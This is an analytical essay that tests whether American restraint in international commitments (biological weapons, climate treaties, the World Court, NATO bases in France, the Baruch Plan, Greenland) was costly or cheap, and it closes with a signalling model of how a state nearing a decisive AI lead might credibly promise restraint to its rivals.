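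The United States was willing to lose something in court in the same autumn that it was preparing to walk out of the other case. It had more control beforehand in the dispute with Canada, and it could bear a loss there. It knew exactly what the dispute was about before it agreed to go to court, and the two governments had a strong say in which judges would sit. The worst outcome was a line close to the one Canada had asked for. A settled boundary was also useful wherever it ran, because fishing fleets and oil companies could then plan around it.

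The selection effect operates here on individual lawsuits, because a government that consents case by case will consent mainly to cases it can bear to lose. Compulsory jurisdiction was supposed to remove that choice, but the United States kept part of it through reservations and took back the rest in 1985 by withdrawing its acceptance. It still accepts the Court's authority under particular treaties.

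### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had been developing since the Second World War. He did not wait for the Soviet Union or anyone else to do the same. The declassified papers suggest that giving up this whole class of weapons was a much smaller sacrifice than it appears, which weakens the decision as evidence against the critique.

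The administration had something to gain from a gesture. The secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review in April because he expected growing criticism of the programmes, as his memorandum shows (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). The Vietnam War had already made them a target. The American ambassador to the United Nations also wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that his delegation would be in difficulty if the country had no settled position. The ambassador's letter appears in the State Department's document collection *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

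The United States seemed to have little to lose by giving up lethal biological weapons. The staff of the National Security Council, which advised the president, concluded in a summary that the weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could be sure where a disease would spread or how many soldiers it would stop. If an enemy attacked first, the Americans might take days to notice, and their reply would take days more to work. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would have done the killing before biological weapons took effect. All the agencies involved, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, opposed keeping a lethal capability.

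Officials from these agencies met on 30 October to review the options. According to the minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, wanted to keep the full range of weapons but said the country had no militarily significant stock of lethal agents. When Kissinger asked why anyone would need them in a war that had gone nuclear, Vannoy said it would depend on how much destruction was wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there could be kept out of Eastern Europe.

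Vannoy's better argument was that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear arms, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force and have nothing to match it. He also described using a non-lethal agent against an enemy on an island, where it would produce a high fever within two to four days. Others at the meeting doubted it would work reliably.

The review also covered chemical weapons, which allows a comparison. The decisions in the last column come from the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which Kissinger signed on the day of Nixon's announcement.

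| Weapon | How the review judged it | What Nixon decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal biological | No clear military use | Give it up |
| Incapacitating biological | Little use, except for striking first at a weak and unprepared enemy | Give it up |
| Lethal chemical | Possible use in deterring or answering a Soviet chemical attack in Europe | Keep it for retaliation and repeat the promise not to use it first |
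| Incapacitating chemical | No effective agent yet, and the same narrow use as the biological kind | Promise not to use it first |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Tear gas was helping American troops kill the enemy in Vietnam with fewer losses | Keep both free for use in war |

Officials kept more of the weapons they thought were more useful. The United States held about 30,000 tons of chemical agents at the time. Laird wanted to destroy or neutralise the mustard gas, about 13,000 tons of the total, and to develop a newer type of weapon before producing any more. The review did not cover nuclear weapons. When the officials discussed promising not to use lethal chemicals first, Warren Nutter, an assistant secretary of defense, pointed out that the government had always carefully avoided making a final statement of that kind about nuclear weapons.

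In the minutes, Kissinger assumed that a promise not to use chemical weapons first would cause no trouble, since "we could always change our mind". Ronald Spiers of the State Department answered that it would be difficult to reverse a declared policy. Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and another State Department official, Richard Pedersen, observed that if the United States limited itself anyway, it could support the treaty for what it would gain from it. Kissinger agreed that this was an argument for the treaty, and added that other countries might not know the Americans had already made the decision. On this reasoning, the treaty would have required the United States to give up very little beyond what it had already decided to give up for its own reasons.

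Restraint may even have benefited the United States. Everyone at the meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before it could acquire nuclear ones. A general ban would therefore have helped protect the lead of states that already had nuclear weapons, and a predatory America would have wanted that at least as much as a moderate one.

Incapacitating agents are a partial exception. According to the staff summary, their one real advantage was in attacking "third world" forces that could not retaliate, which is the sort of war a domineering great power might expect to fight. Such a power should have found them harder to give up than a moderate one would. But the agents were unproven, and tear gas, which already worked against that kind of enemy, stayed in use.

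### Who was checking?

Nixon's decision allowed research on defence, including as much work on offensive agents as defence required. The officials had not agreed on where defensive research ended. Vannoy said it was impossible to test defences without offensive weapons, while the White House science office thought that leaving out the engineering work would be enough to mark a programme as defensive. Vannoy also said that the United States could not find out whether another country was making the weapons without inspecting the site, but the treaty that opened for signature in 1972 did not provide for inspectors.

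With nobody checking from outside, the CIA broke Nixon's order. Wampler describes how a Senate committee discovered in 1975 that the agency had kept a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. The stock was tiny by military standards but could have made a great many people ill. The breach is probably better evidence about control over the CIA than about Nixon's intentions, but other countries could not make that distinction at the time.

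The gesture evidently did not reassure the Soviet Union, the government whose opinion mattered most. It kept and expanded its own programme. Wampler thinks that revelations about the CIA, and the research still allowed, helped persuade Soviet officials that the Americans had never really stopped. They may have wanted the weapons anyway.

In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added monitoring to the Biological Weapons Convention. It said that it doubted the monitoring would work and that it feared for American defensive research and companies' secrets. As far as is publicly known, the United States has kept to the ban itself, but it declined the monitoring that would have let others check.

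### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2007) asks why the United States pushed hard for Montreal but refused to join Kyoto. The problems are similar in that both come from long-lived gases that many countries emit, and the United States was a leading source of both. It accounted for almost half the world's use of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons in the mid-1970s and about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions some thirty years later.

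He answers that American officials compared the costs and benefits to Americans. For Montreal, the estimated benefits far exceeded the costs, and the main justification was the projected harm to Americans' health. The United States stood to lose so much from a thinner ozone layer that it would have gained by making the required cuts even if no other country had made any. For Kyoto, prominent studies suggested that the costs to the United States would far exceed the benefits, and some of the most influential projected a net loss for it even if every member complied.

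Sunstein points out that neither agreement presented the United States with a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Downs and colleagues' model. Cheating on Montreal would have made no sense for a country that wanted to make the cuts anyway, so *c* was below zero. He thinks it plausible that joining Kyoto would not have benefited the United States on balance, even if American compliance had made everyone else comply. On those estimates, *c* was greater than *v*, and enforcement against other members would not have changed that.

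The Senate's votes fit this. It approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in March 1988. When Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, he said it would seriously harm the American economy and cited a Senate vote of 95 to 0 as proof of a consensus against it. In that vote, held in July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the protocol, the Senate told the president not to sign any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. The Senate never voted on Kyoto itself, because President Clinton signed it without sending it for approval. Kyoto therefore does not appear in any record of American compliance.

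Sunstein's argument is better than many versions of the critique because he takes the costs from studies available when officials decided, rather than inferring them from the decision. But he says he is describing how officials saw the costs, not endorsing the figures. Some studies under Clinton found that Kyoto would be cheap, although even people inside the administration doubted them. In 1997 more than 2,500 economists, including eight Nobel laureates, signed a statement that many policies to reduce greenhouse gases would bring more benefits than costs. Politics may have influenced which studies became "prominent" in Washington.

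Daniel Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, objects that the comparison plays down the differences between the two problems. Far more activities cause climate change, he says, and dealing with it takes much broader and deeper measures. He also distrusts cost-benefit analysis. I think the first objection, if anything, helps the critique, since a treaty covering power stations, cars and farms requires deeper changes than one covering refrigerants and spray cans, and we would expect a state to balk at deeper changes.

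The Montreal and Kyoto treaties are not much use for telling a moderate hegemon from a predatory one, because either kind would care about its citizens' skin cancer and its electricity prices. American enthusiasm for Montreal was therefore no evidence of benign intentions, and the American refusal of Kyoto was poor evidence of bad ones.

### What it cost to leave in 2025 and 2026

Kyoto grew out of an earlier treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set no binding limits on emissions. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Convention and 65 other bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 31 within the United Nations and 35 outside it. They include the International Law Commission, the panel of scientists that assesses climate research and the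 UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their trade in major weapons. A year earlier, according to NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations* (2026), Trump had decided to withdraw the country from the Paris Agreement on climate change and, for the third time, from UNESCO.

The government's stated reasons are consistent with the cheap-restraint critique. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says the bodies "no longer serve American interests". JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the complaint that many of them promote "global governance" in conflict with American sovereignty.

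The immediate burden of leaving was very light. The president consulted his cabinet and signed a memorandum, and some of the treaties require a period of notice. Few of these organisations, if any, can punish a member for leaving. Any heavier burden would come later, for example if other governments wrote rules without American advice or relied less on the next American promise. Nine months is too short to measure that.

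However, the list doesn't fit the idea that restraint stops when it becomes burdensome. It includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European road research laboratories. None of these is likely to have blocked something the United States badly wanted. Staying was a small burden, and the government had decided that the benefit was smaller. For a weak state this is a separate danger from the one the critics describe, because an arrangement can end without any conflict of interest if a new government stops valuing it.

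NATO, the International Monetary Fund and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, are not on the list. The critique can explain this fairly easily, because they provide things that American governments of both parties have wanted, and the United States has enough votes in the Fund to block major decisions. But according to the memorandum, the review is continuing, so the United States could still withdraw from these bodies.

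### Would other explanations predict the same thing?

In all three of the older cases, the United States kept its commitments where they required little sacrifice and avoided them where they required more, as the critique predicts. Restraint ended when the stakes were still well short of survival or military primacy. However, several other explanations predict much of the same pattern.

One objection is that hegemons are not special in this respect. France did not appear at the World Court when Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific, and it ended its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction in 1974, eleven years before the United States did. Canada joined Kyoto and then left when it was going to miss its target by a wide margin. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) discusses Sunstein's observation that Britain's positions were roughly the opposite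 of America's, since Britain was reluctant about ozone and keen on limiting greenhouse gases. Ordinary states also seem to act on costs. This broadens the critique without refuting it, although France also had a Security Council veto, and a country without one might have found it harder to withdraw.

Domestic politics is a more serious rival explanation. The critique treats the United States as a single actor comparing *c* with *v*, but particular people made these decisions for their own reasons. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a determined minority can block one that would benefit most Americans. The Senate added Connally's eight words, and Truman might well have accepted the Court's jurisdiction without them. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares the United States and Australia, which had declined to ratify Kyoto, with Japan, Russia, Canada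 and the European Union, which had ratified it. Its framework gives weight to elections, leaders' moral commitments and political institutions as well as to the cost of compliance.

The Paris Agreement is the best evidence for this explanation. The United States joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and has now left again. These reversals followed changes in control of the White House, while the cost of cutting emissions did not swing back and forth. Each president surely had his own estimate of *c* and *v*, but if those estimates explain the reversals, we still need domestic politics to explain the estimates.

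The design of the rules matters too. Kyoto placed no limits on China or India, the ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the World Court let any state leave its compulsory jurisdiction after a notice period the state had set for itself. Rules like these would probably have done little to restrain any state that found them inconvenient. Comparing two cases with the same design but different stakes would be useful, but the Gulf of Maine and Nicaragua cases don't quite allow this, because the United States chose to bring the first to court and tried to keep the second out.

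Officials may also have doubted that a rule would achieve anything. Bush called Kyoto ineffective as well as harmful, and his administration said something similar about the biological weapons protocol. A government that rejects a burdensome rule because it won't work might still accept one that would. But doubts about effectiveness can also be a convenient excuse when the real objection is the burden. In the 1969 records, officials said privately that the weapons were of little use. For Kyoto and the 2001 protocol, the evidence here is mostly public statements, which deserve less trust.

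Paris offers a little evidence on this as well. It lets each country choose its own target, includes China and India, and has no penalty for falling short, so it met several of the American objections to Kyoto. The United States has still left it twice, which suggests that those objections were not the full explanation. The exits are also hard for the simplest version of the critique to explain, because an agreement that lets each country set its own target imposes about as small a burden as an agreement can.

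## Cases in which the United States paid, or offered to pay, a real cost

A defender of Ikenberry would choose different cases. American troops left France in 1967 because the French president asked them to. For most of the 1950s Washington let European governments discriminate against American exports, and in 1946 it offered to hand its atomic monopoly to an international body. These examples deserve as much suspicion as the critic's, and the same five questions apply to them. None clearly shows costly restraint in the strict sense (*c* greater than *v*), but some involved a real sacrifice, which is enough to refute the claim that American restraint never required one.

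### France asks the Americans to leave

On 7 March 1966 Charles de Gaulle told President Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated commands and recover full sovereignty over its territory, which he said the permanent presence of allied forces impaired. France would stay in the alliance itself. In *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*, he wrote that France would still fight beside any ally that suffered an unprovoked attack, and that it was ready to discuss which facilities the allies might use in a war. Three weeks later his government proposed that American bases and NATO's military headquarters be removed from France by 1 April 1967.

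According to Defense Department testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *Settlement for "Freloc" Debt* (1975), the United States had to move about 70,000 people, including families, from 186 installations. It also had to move some 820,000 tons of equipment and supplies stored in France, worth $1.2 billion. The facilities it had to give up had originally cost it $467 million.

The United States also lost a safer supply route. Supplies had travelled from the Atlantic ports across France to the Rhine, at right angles to the likely front. Alan James, who advised the American command in Europe on foreign policy, recalled that the new supply line would have to run parallel to the front, contrary to military doctrine. An enemy who broke through could cut such a line more easily.

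In January 1969 the United States asked France for $378 million, including $276 million for the lost use of facilities and the rest for moving out. American officials raised the claim at least 22 times after that. France offered about $43 million in 1972, and the two governments later settled on $100 million. The United States had promised to share a little over a third of any payment with its other allies, who had agreed to reimburse up to $96 million of its relocation costs. It therefore kept about $65 million of the settlement, roughly a sixth of its original claim.

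This was a real loss, but a small one for the United States. Even the full claim was about half of one per cent of annual American defence spending at the time. The move also let the United States cut 18,000 military posts in France and Germany.

It is harder to say which rule restrained the Americans. Four of the five base agreements were to last as long as the North Atlantic Treaty unless both governments agreed to end them sooner, so their terms allowed the Americans to stay. In its reply of 12 April, reprinted in CVCE's *Response from the U.S. Government to the Aide-mémoire of the French Government* (2012), the United States made this point but also said it would remove its facilities as promptly as possible. It asked France to follow the procedure in the fifth agreement, which allowed two years for consultation and notice.

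De Gaulle refused. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, the American ambassador, Charles Bohlen, reports that when he received the refusal, he told the French foreign minister that France was violating the agreements and that the United States could discuss the French date only under legal protest. The Americans could not take the matter to the World Court because in May 1966 France stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about national defence. This exception was much like those the United States had written into its own declaration twenty years earlier.

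The United States gave up a position that the written agreements supported and respected a more basic principle, that a state may keep troops in another country only with that country's consent. This is a problem for Ikenberry's argument, because NATO's institutions and the related treaties did not make the Americans leave and, if anything, gave them a legal argument for staying.

### What Washington considered instead

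Nobody senior seems to have proposed staying in France against de Gaulle's wishes. John Leddy, then assistant secretary of state for European affairs, says in ADST's *France Has DeGaulle to Withdraw from NATO* (2014), a collection of diplomats' recollections, that nobody ever considered it. Officials argued instead about how harshly to treat France. Dean Acheson, who had been secretary of state when the allies founded NATO, returned as an adviser and worked on a reply meant to turn Western Europe, and perhaps the French themselves, against de Gaulle. Johnson rewrote the draft in much friendlier terms.

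George Vest, a junior official at the time, remembered a meeting at which Acheson and others wanted to minimize relations with France and retaliate in every way they could. By Vest's account, McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, said they were proposing to expel France from NATO and that the president would want to think carefully first. Vest may have misremembered some of this, since Bundy had left his post a week before de Gaulle's letter arrived. Vest also recalled telling Acheson that most European governments would refuse to join in punishing France.

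*Memorandum from President Johnson to Secretary of State Rusk*, from 1966, shows that Johnson saw no benefit in debating the French position and wanted his officials to get on with rebuilding NATO outside France. The Sun Journal quotes him as telling his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that when a man asks you to leave his house, "you get your hat and go". But he was angry enough to have Dean Rusk ask de Gaulle whether the Americans should take their war cemeteries with them, according to Rusk's recollection in Prospect's *The way we were*.

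American officials also looked for something in return. France wanted to keep its troops in West Germany if the Germans agreed. Leddy, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, records that Rusk, McNamara and Acheson decided to support the Germans if they insisted that the French stay under NATO command or leave. If the Germans preferred a new arrangement, the Americans would urge them to demand rights to cross and fly over France in exchange.

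The restraint was fairly easy for Washington. France was staying in the alliance, and other allies could take the troops and the headquarters. The bases depended on French ports, railways and workers, so they would have been of little use in a hostile country. Using force against an ally would also have wrecked the alliance that the bases existed to defend. According to the Office of the Historian's overview of the crisis, Johnson avoided a direct confrontation and worked through NATO, and discussions among the other fourteen members left France isolated. Washington valued the alliance far more than the French bases, so it could accept losing them.

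Restraint can be informative even when it requires little sacrifice. In November 1956 Hungary announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and within days Soviet troops overthrew its government. The Soviet leaders had other reasons to invade, but they clearly feared losing control of their allies. Leaving France quietly would have been much harder for a hegemon that ruled its allies by force than it was for the United States, because other allies might have followed the French example. Other governments could therefore learn something from the American departure about what kind of hegemon they were dealing with, though not how Washington would have answered the same letter from West Germany, which lay on the front line and where the loss would have been far greater.

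The departure from the Philippines looks similar but is weaker evidence. In September 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have extended the American lease on the naval base at Subic Bay by ten years. The existing agreement was expiring, so this time the text supported the host's position, and the Americans handed over Subic in November 1992. Subic had been one of their most important bases in Asia, with repair yards that were hard to replace. But the Cold War was over, and Washington had already decided to abandon the other large base, Clark, after Mount Pinatubo covered it in ash in June 1991. The rule was clearer than in the French case, but the sacrifice was probably smaller relative to American needs, and the United States could again bear it.

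### Letting Europe discriminate against American goods

After the war, European governments were short of dollars and traded with one another largely through bilateral deals. If France earned Belgian francs, it could not readily use them to pay a debt to Britain. The European Payments Union, which about sixteen governments set up in 1950 with $350 million of American money, solved this problem. Every month, it added up each member's debts to all the others and claims on them. Each country then settled a single balance with the Union, partly in gold or dollars and partly on credit.

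The members also agreed to lift import quotas on one another's goods, while keeping many of their quotas on goods from the dollar area. A Dutch manufacturer might be free to buy a German machine but need a licence to import a better American one. This discriminated against American exporters and went against the open trade that the United States had wanted since the war. The postwar agreements allowed exceptions for countries short of foreign currency, so the Europeans were not simply breaking the rules.

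A rough calculation suggests that the sacrifice was less than a tenth of one per cent of American output. In 1950 the United States exported about $3 billion of goods to Western Europe, and its economy produced about $300 billion. A generous estimate is that discrimination kept out another $1 billion of goods a year. Most of the workers and factories involved could have made something else, so the loss to the country as a whole might have been a fifth of this amount, or $200 million.

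Even that is probably too high for the early years, because Europeans could spend only the dollars they earned, borrowed or received as aid. If a Dutch official refused a licence for the machine from Ohio, the Netherlands had more dollars left to spend on American wheat. The quotas therefore affected which Americans made sales more than how much they sold in total, except when governments saved the dollars as reserves. The American sacrifice grew as Europe recovered, because governments kept some quotas after their shortage of dollars had eased.

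Parts of the American government saw the discrimination as a drawback. The Treasury worried that Europe would become a permanent closed bloc and that the Union would undermine the International Monetary Fund. Officials at the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, saw the discrimination as a benefit because they thought more trade within Europe would speed up recovery, reduce the need for aid and tie West Germany to its neighbours. The agency largely won the argument.

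Washington had also tried insisting on the stricter rule. As a condition of a large American loan, Britain had to let holders of pounds exchange them for dollars from July 1947. So many people exchanged their pounds that London suspended the arrangement after five weeks. The Americans learned that their preferred rules could bankrupt the countries they wanted to strengthen. Trachtenberg notes that the Europeans later solved their payments problems with the help of American transfers made for Cold War purposes, rather than by drawing on the Fund.

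The United States could bear this restraint, and in the first few years it sacrificed fairly little. The restraint does distinguish the United States from a hegemon that wanted to keep its allies poor and dependent. But a hegemon that planned to dominate its allies politically, and needed them strong against the Soviet Union, would have accepted the same arrangement.

### Did allies change American decisions?

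If Vest was right that European objections helped protect France from punishment, allies could sometimes restrain Washington without invoking any rule. The German political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen made the fullest case for such influence in *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995). Jervis cites the book to support his view that institutions shape what a strong state wants, and he suggests that America's willingness to listen to Western Europe is hard to separate from NATO.

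Risse-Kappen chose cases in which we would expect allies to have little influence because the United States was much stronger and believed its own security was at stake. The main ones were the Korean War, the Suez crisis of 1956, the nuclear test ban negotiations from 1958 to 1963 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For each decision, he used government documents to trace what American officials wanted at first, what the allies asked for and whether the officials changed course.

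Risse-Kappen concluded that the Europeans, particularly the British, had considerable influence on American policy. In December 1950, after President Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge him not to widen the Korean War. Risse-Kappen argues that allied pressure helped keep the war limited. He also gives the British much of the credit for keeping the test ban negotiations going until the treaty of 1963.

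In his explanation, the allies were democracies that saw themselves as one community, whose norms required them to consult one another. Allied diplomats could also strengthen their side of an argument inside Washington by forming coalitions with American officials who agreed with them. He treats Suez as an exception that supports this account. Britain and France secretly planned an attack on Egypt with Israel and deceived the Americans about it. Once they broke the norm of consultation, Washington stopped treating them as partners and used pressure on the pound to make them withdraw.

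A realist can accept much of this history and attribute it to the allies' political weight, as Trachtenberg does. One of his examples is the multilateral force, an American plan of the early 1960s for allies to share in operating nuclear missiles at sea. According to the Office of the Historian, Washington hoped to give the West Germans a part in managing NATO's nuclear weapons while keeping American control of them. France opposed the plan, Britain had strong reservations, and it was never carried out. No norm of consultation is needed to explain this, because Washington could not make allies join a force they did not want.

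The case of South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, is also hard to explain by democratic community. In June 1953 he released some 27,000 prisoners of war to try to wreck the armistice talks, and he obtained an American defence treaty in return for not obstructing the agreement. Rhee was an authoritarian ruler who hardly respected the norm of consultation, and he had influence because he could disrupt the armistice.

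The main difficulty is knowing what the United States would have done without its allies. Truman's own military chiefs did not want a war with China, which they thought would leave Europe exposed. Kennedy and his advisers worried constantly during the missile crisis about Berlin and allied opinion, but chose the blockade before consulting the allies. Kennedy then secretly promised, without telling the Turks, to remove American missiles from Turkey. Vietnam is an obvious contrast to Risse-Kappen's cases, because Johnson escalated the war despite the doubts of several European allies.

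Risse-Kappen's study is good evidence that American officials listened to their allies. On the test ban, they probably accepted some real inconvenience by doing so, which would make it a case of affordable restraint. Korea and Cuba cannot be classified, because American officials were already inclined to be cautious in much the way the allies wanted. In the missile crisis, core interests were at stake and the allies had the least say over the initial decision, as the narrow version of the critique predicts.

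### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, offered the United Nations a plan to give them up. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs, and would license and inspect harmless uses. Most of the plan came from a report that a committee under Acheson had published in March with the help of David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants under national control, and thought violations would be easier to notice if no government was allowed to own such plants.

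Baruch left the timetable to negotiation, but the order was clear. The authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. It would then take over the production plants, while the United States released technical information in stages. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over the rest of its knowledge only when the system of control was working and punishments were in place.

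He also added a condition of his own, that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment for breaking the agreement. The United States would have given up its veto over such punishments too, but this was a much smaller concession for it than for the Soviet Union, because most members of the United Nations in 1946 were friendly to Washington. Acheson thought the condition added nothing useful, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

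The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. Governments would first sign a ban on making, keeping and using atomic weapons, and would destroy existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. Arrangements for control would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. Soviet officials objected that the American plan would preserve the American monopoly indefinitely while foreigners inspected Soviet territory and a body with a pro-American majority ran part of Soviet industry. In December the UN commission approved the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposals had no effect without Soviet agreement.

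Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. If the American plan had broken down halfway, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned where the Soviet Union kept its uranium and how far its scientists had got. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would already have destroyed its bombs by the time of a breakdown, in return for a promise nobody could check. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained to Truman in July that the American stages asked the Russians to give up their only bargaining cards, while the United States decided when to give up its own.

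Historians disagree about whether the offer was sincere. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, thinks that Stalin was determined to have one and that no American proposal would have stopped him. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks that the other's terms required. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), treat the plan largely as a way to avoid real international control and leave Moscow with the blame.

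There is evidence for each view. The committee under Acheson had plainly worked hard on a scheme it hoped the Soviet Union might accept. But Truman gave the negotiations to Baruch, who made the terms stricter. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that month. None of this proves bad faith, since a moderate government that distrusted Stalin might have done the same.

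An offer also costs less than the act it describes, because the other side may refuse. If *p* is the probability that the other side accepts and *c* is the cost of the concession, the expected cost of the offer is *p* × *c*. Suppose giving up the bomb would cost a predatory government 100, and the goodwill it gained by offering would be worth 20. If the government thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that Stalin would accept, the offer would have an expected cost of only 5, so the government would make it. The offer would distinguish a moderate government from a predatory one only if *p* were above one in five. Few American officials can have thought the chance was that high by the summer of 1946.

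The concession may also have been smaller than it looks. Many scientists expected the Soviet Union to have a bomb within about five years, and it tested one in August 1949. The United States was therefore offering to trade a temporary lead for a permanent ban on everyone else's bombs, and its scientists would still have known how to build more bombs if the ban collapsed. But the Soviet army was much larger than any other in Europe, and without the bomb the United States would have had less to counter it with.

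If the United States had carried out the plan, it would have given up something very close to a core stake, and this would be the best candidate for costly restraint in the American record. The case cannot be classified because the United States never had to follow through. The offer alone is weak evidence of what it would have done if the Soviet Union had accepted.

### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, an American ally since 1949. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out using military or economic force to gain control of it. He renewed the demand a year later, and several European allies sent small groups of soldiers to the island. On 17 January 2026 he announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries, starting at 10 per cent in February and rising to 25 per cent in June, to stay in place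 until they agreed to an American purchase. Four days later he said he would not use force. After meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he dropped the tariffs, saying the two had reached the framework of a deal.

Alliance ties may be one reason he held back. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had warned that an American attack on another NATO member would end the alliance. But share prices had also fallen sharply the day before he backed down, the European Union was preparing tariffs of its own, and some Republicans in Congress had come out against him. All of this happened within a few days, so we cannot tell from the timing which pressure mattered most.

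The alliance did not prevent the threats. NATO members promise in Article 1 of the treaty not to threaten force in any way inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations, and an ally that refuses to rule out attacking another strains that promise. The tariffs did not breach the treaty, which does not limit tariffs between members. If the alliance helped afterwards, it may have been by giving European governments a reason to stand together, which would fit Trachtenberg's account.

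The United States also had little to gain militarily from owning Greenland. A 1951 defence agreement with Denmark already lets it operate bases there, and like the old agreements with France, it lasts as long as the North Atlantic Treaty. The United States had thousands of troops on the island during the Cold War and chose to reduce its presence, leaving only about 150 by 2025. If the aim was security, it gave up little by respecting Danish sovereignty. Trump gave up more if he valued ownership for its own sake, as he sometimes suggested, though he did not renounce the aim of acquiring the island.

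Greenland cannot be classified either. Nobody outside the White House knows whether Trump ever meant to use force, so we can't say what he gave up by ruling it out. The dispute does give other governments less reason to infer American restraint from the departure from France. Johnson agreed to leave in 1966 even though the agreements supported his staying. Sixty years later, Trump demanded Greenland from Denmark, another ally, when an existing agreement already gave the United States most of the military use of the island. By then the alliance was older and had many more members, so the habits of cooperation that Jervis describes had more time to form.

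## Whether a state about to gain a decisive AI lead could make a costly offer

When Trump dropped his tariffs over Greenland, investors, the European Union and Congress could all still put pressure on him. A state with a large enough lead in AI might not have to worry about such pressure. Some writers expect such a lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the state impose its will on all its rivals and keep that position. Other states would then need the leader's promises more than ever, but could no longer enforce them.

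Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what the United States could offer its rivals before it gains a decisive AI lead. They assume only that rivals may come to fear such a lead, not that AI will produce one. A government that expects to lose its independence in a few years may choose to fight while it still has a chance, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States would therefore benefit if its rivals believed it would use such a lead with restraint.

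Under the proposal, the United States would promise only that it would not threaten any rival's survival, even if its AI made this easy. It could still outgrow other countries and drive hard bargains with them. A demand for Greenland would arguably not break the promise, since Denmark would survive without it.

Patell and Guest argue that this promise is in the United States' own interest, because a war with a strong rival would be terrible even if the United States won, and avoiding one may be worth more than keeping the option of crushing that rival. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. If they are right, the United States could restrain itself without a net loss.

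Patell and Guest direct their proposals mainly at the US government, although companies build the country's most capable AI systems. The government already buys AI from these companies for military use, and it may become more closely involved with them. Foreign governments may also assume a close connection even if none exists. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program made by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

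### Why a sacrifice in advance proves nothing

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's 1997 signalling model in their appendices. The leader is either aggressive or restrained, and its rival does not know which. The leader sends a signal of restraint, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival attacks, war hurts both sides and the leader never gets its decisive advantage. If the rival holds back, the leader gets the advantage and decides whether to use it.

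Suppose war would leave the leader 20 points worse off, and using the advantage is worth 100 points to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one.

| | Aggressive leader | Restrained leader |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | −20 | −20 |
| The rival holds back and the leader uses its advantage | 100 | 0 |
| The rival holds back and the leader does not use its advantage | 0 | 0 |
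| The most the leader would pay in advance for its rival's trust | 120 | 20 |

An aggressive leader would sacrifice up to 120 for trust, because trust turns a loss of 20 into a gain of 100. A restrained leader would sacrifice only up to 20, because it gains only peace. So if a restrained leader is willing to sacrifice 15, an aggressive one is too, and the rival learns nothing. Only an aggressive leader would sacrifice 50, so a very large sacrifice should worry the rival rather than reassure it.

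This does not depend on the particular numbers. The aggressive leader always has the same reason to avoid war as the other type, and it also has a prize to win, so no sunk cost can separate the two types of leader. Patell and Guest show that the same is true of regular payments, such as the yearly expense of hosting inspectors, if the leader has to make them whatever it does with its advantage.

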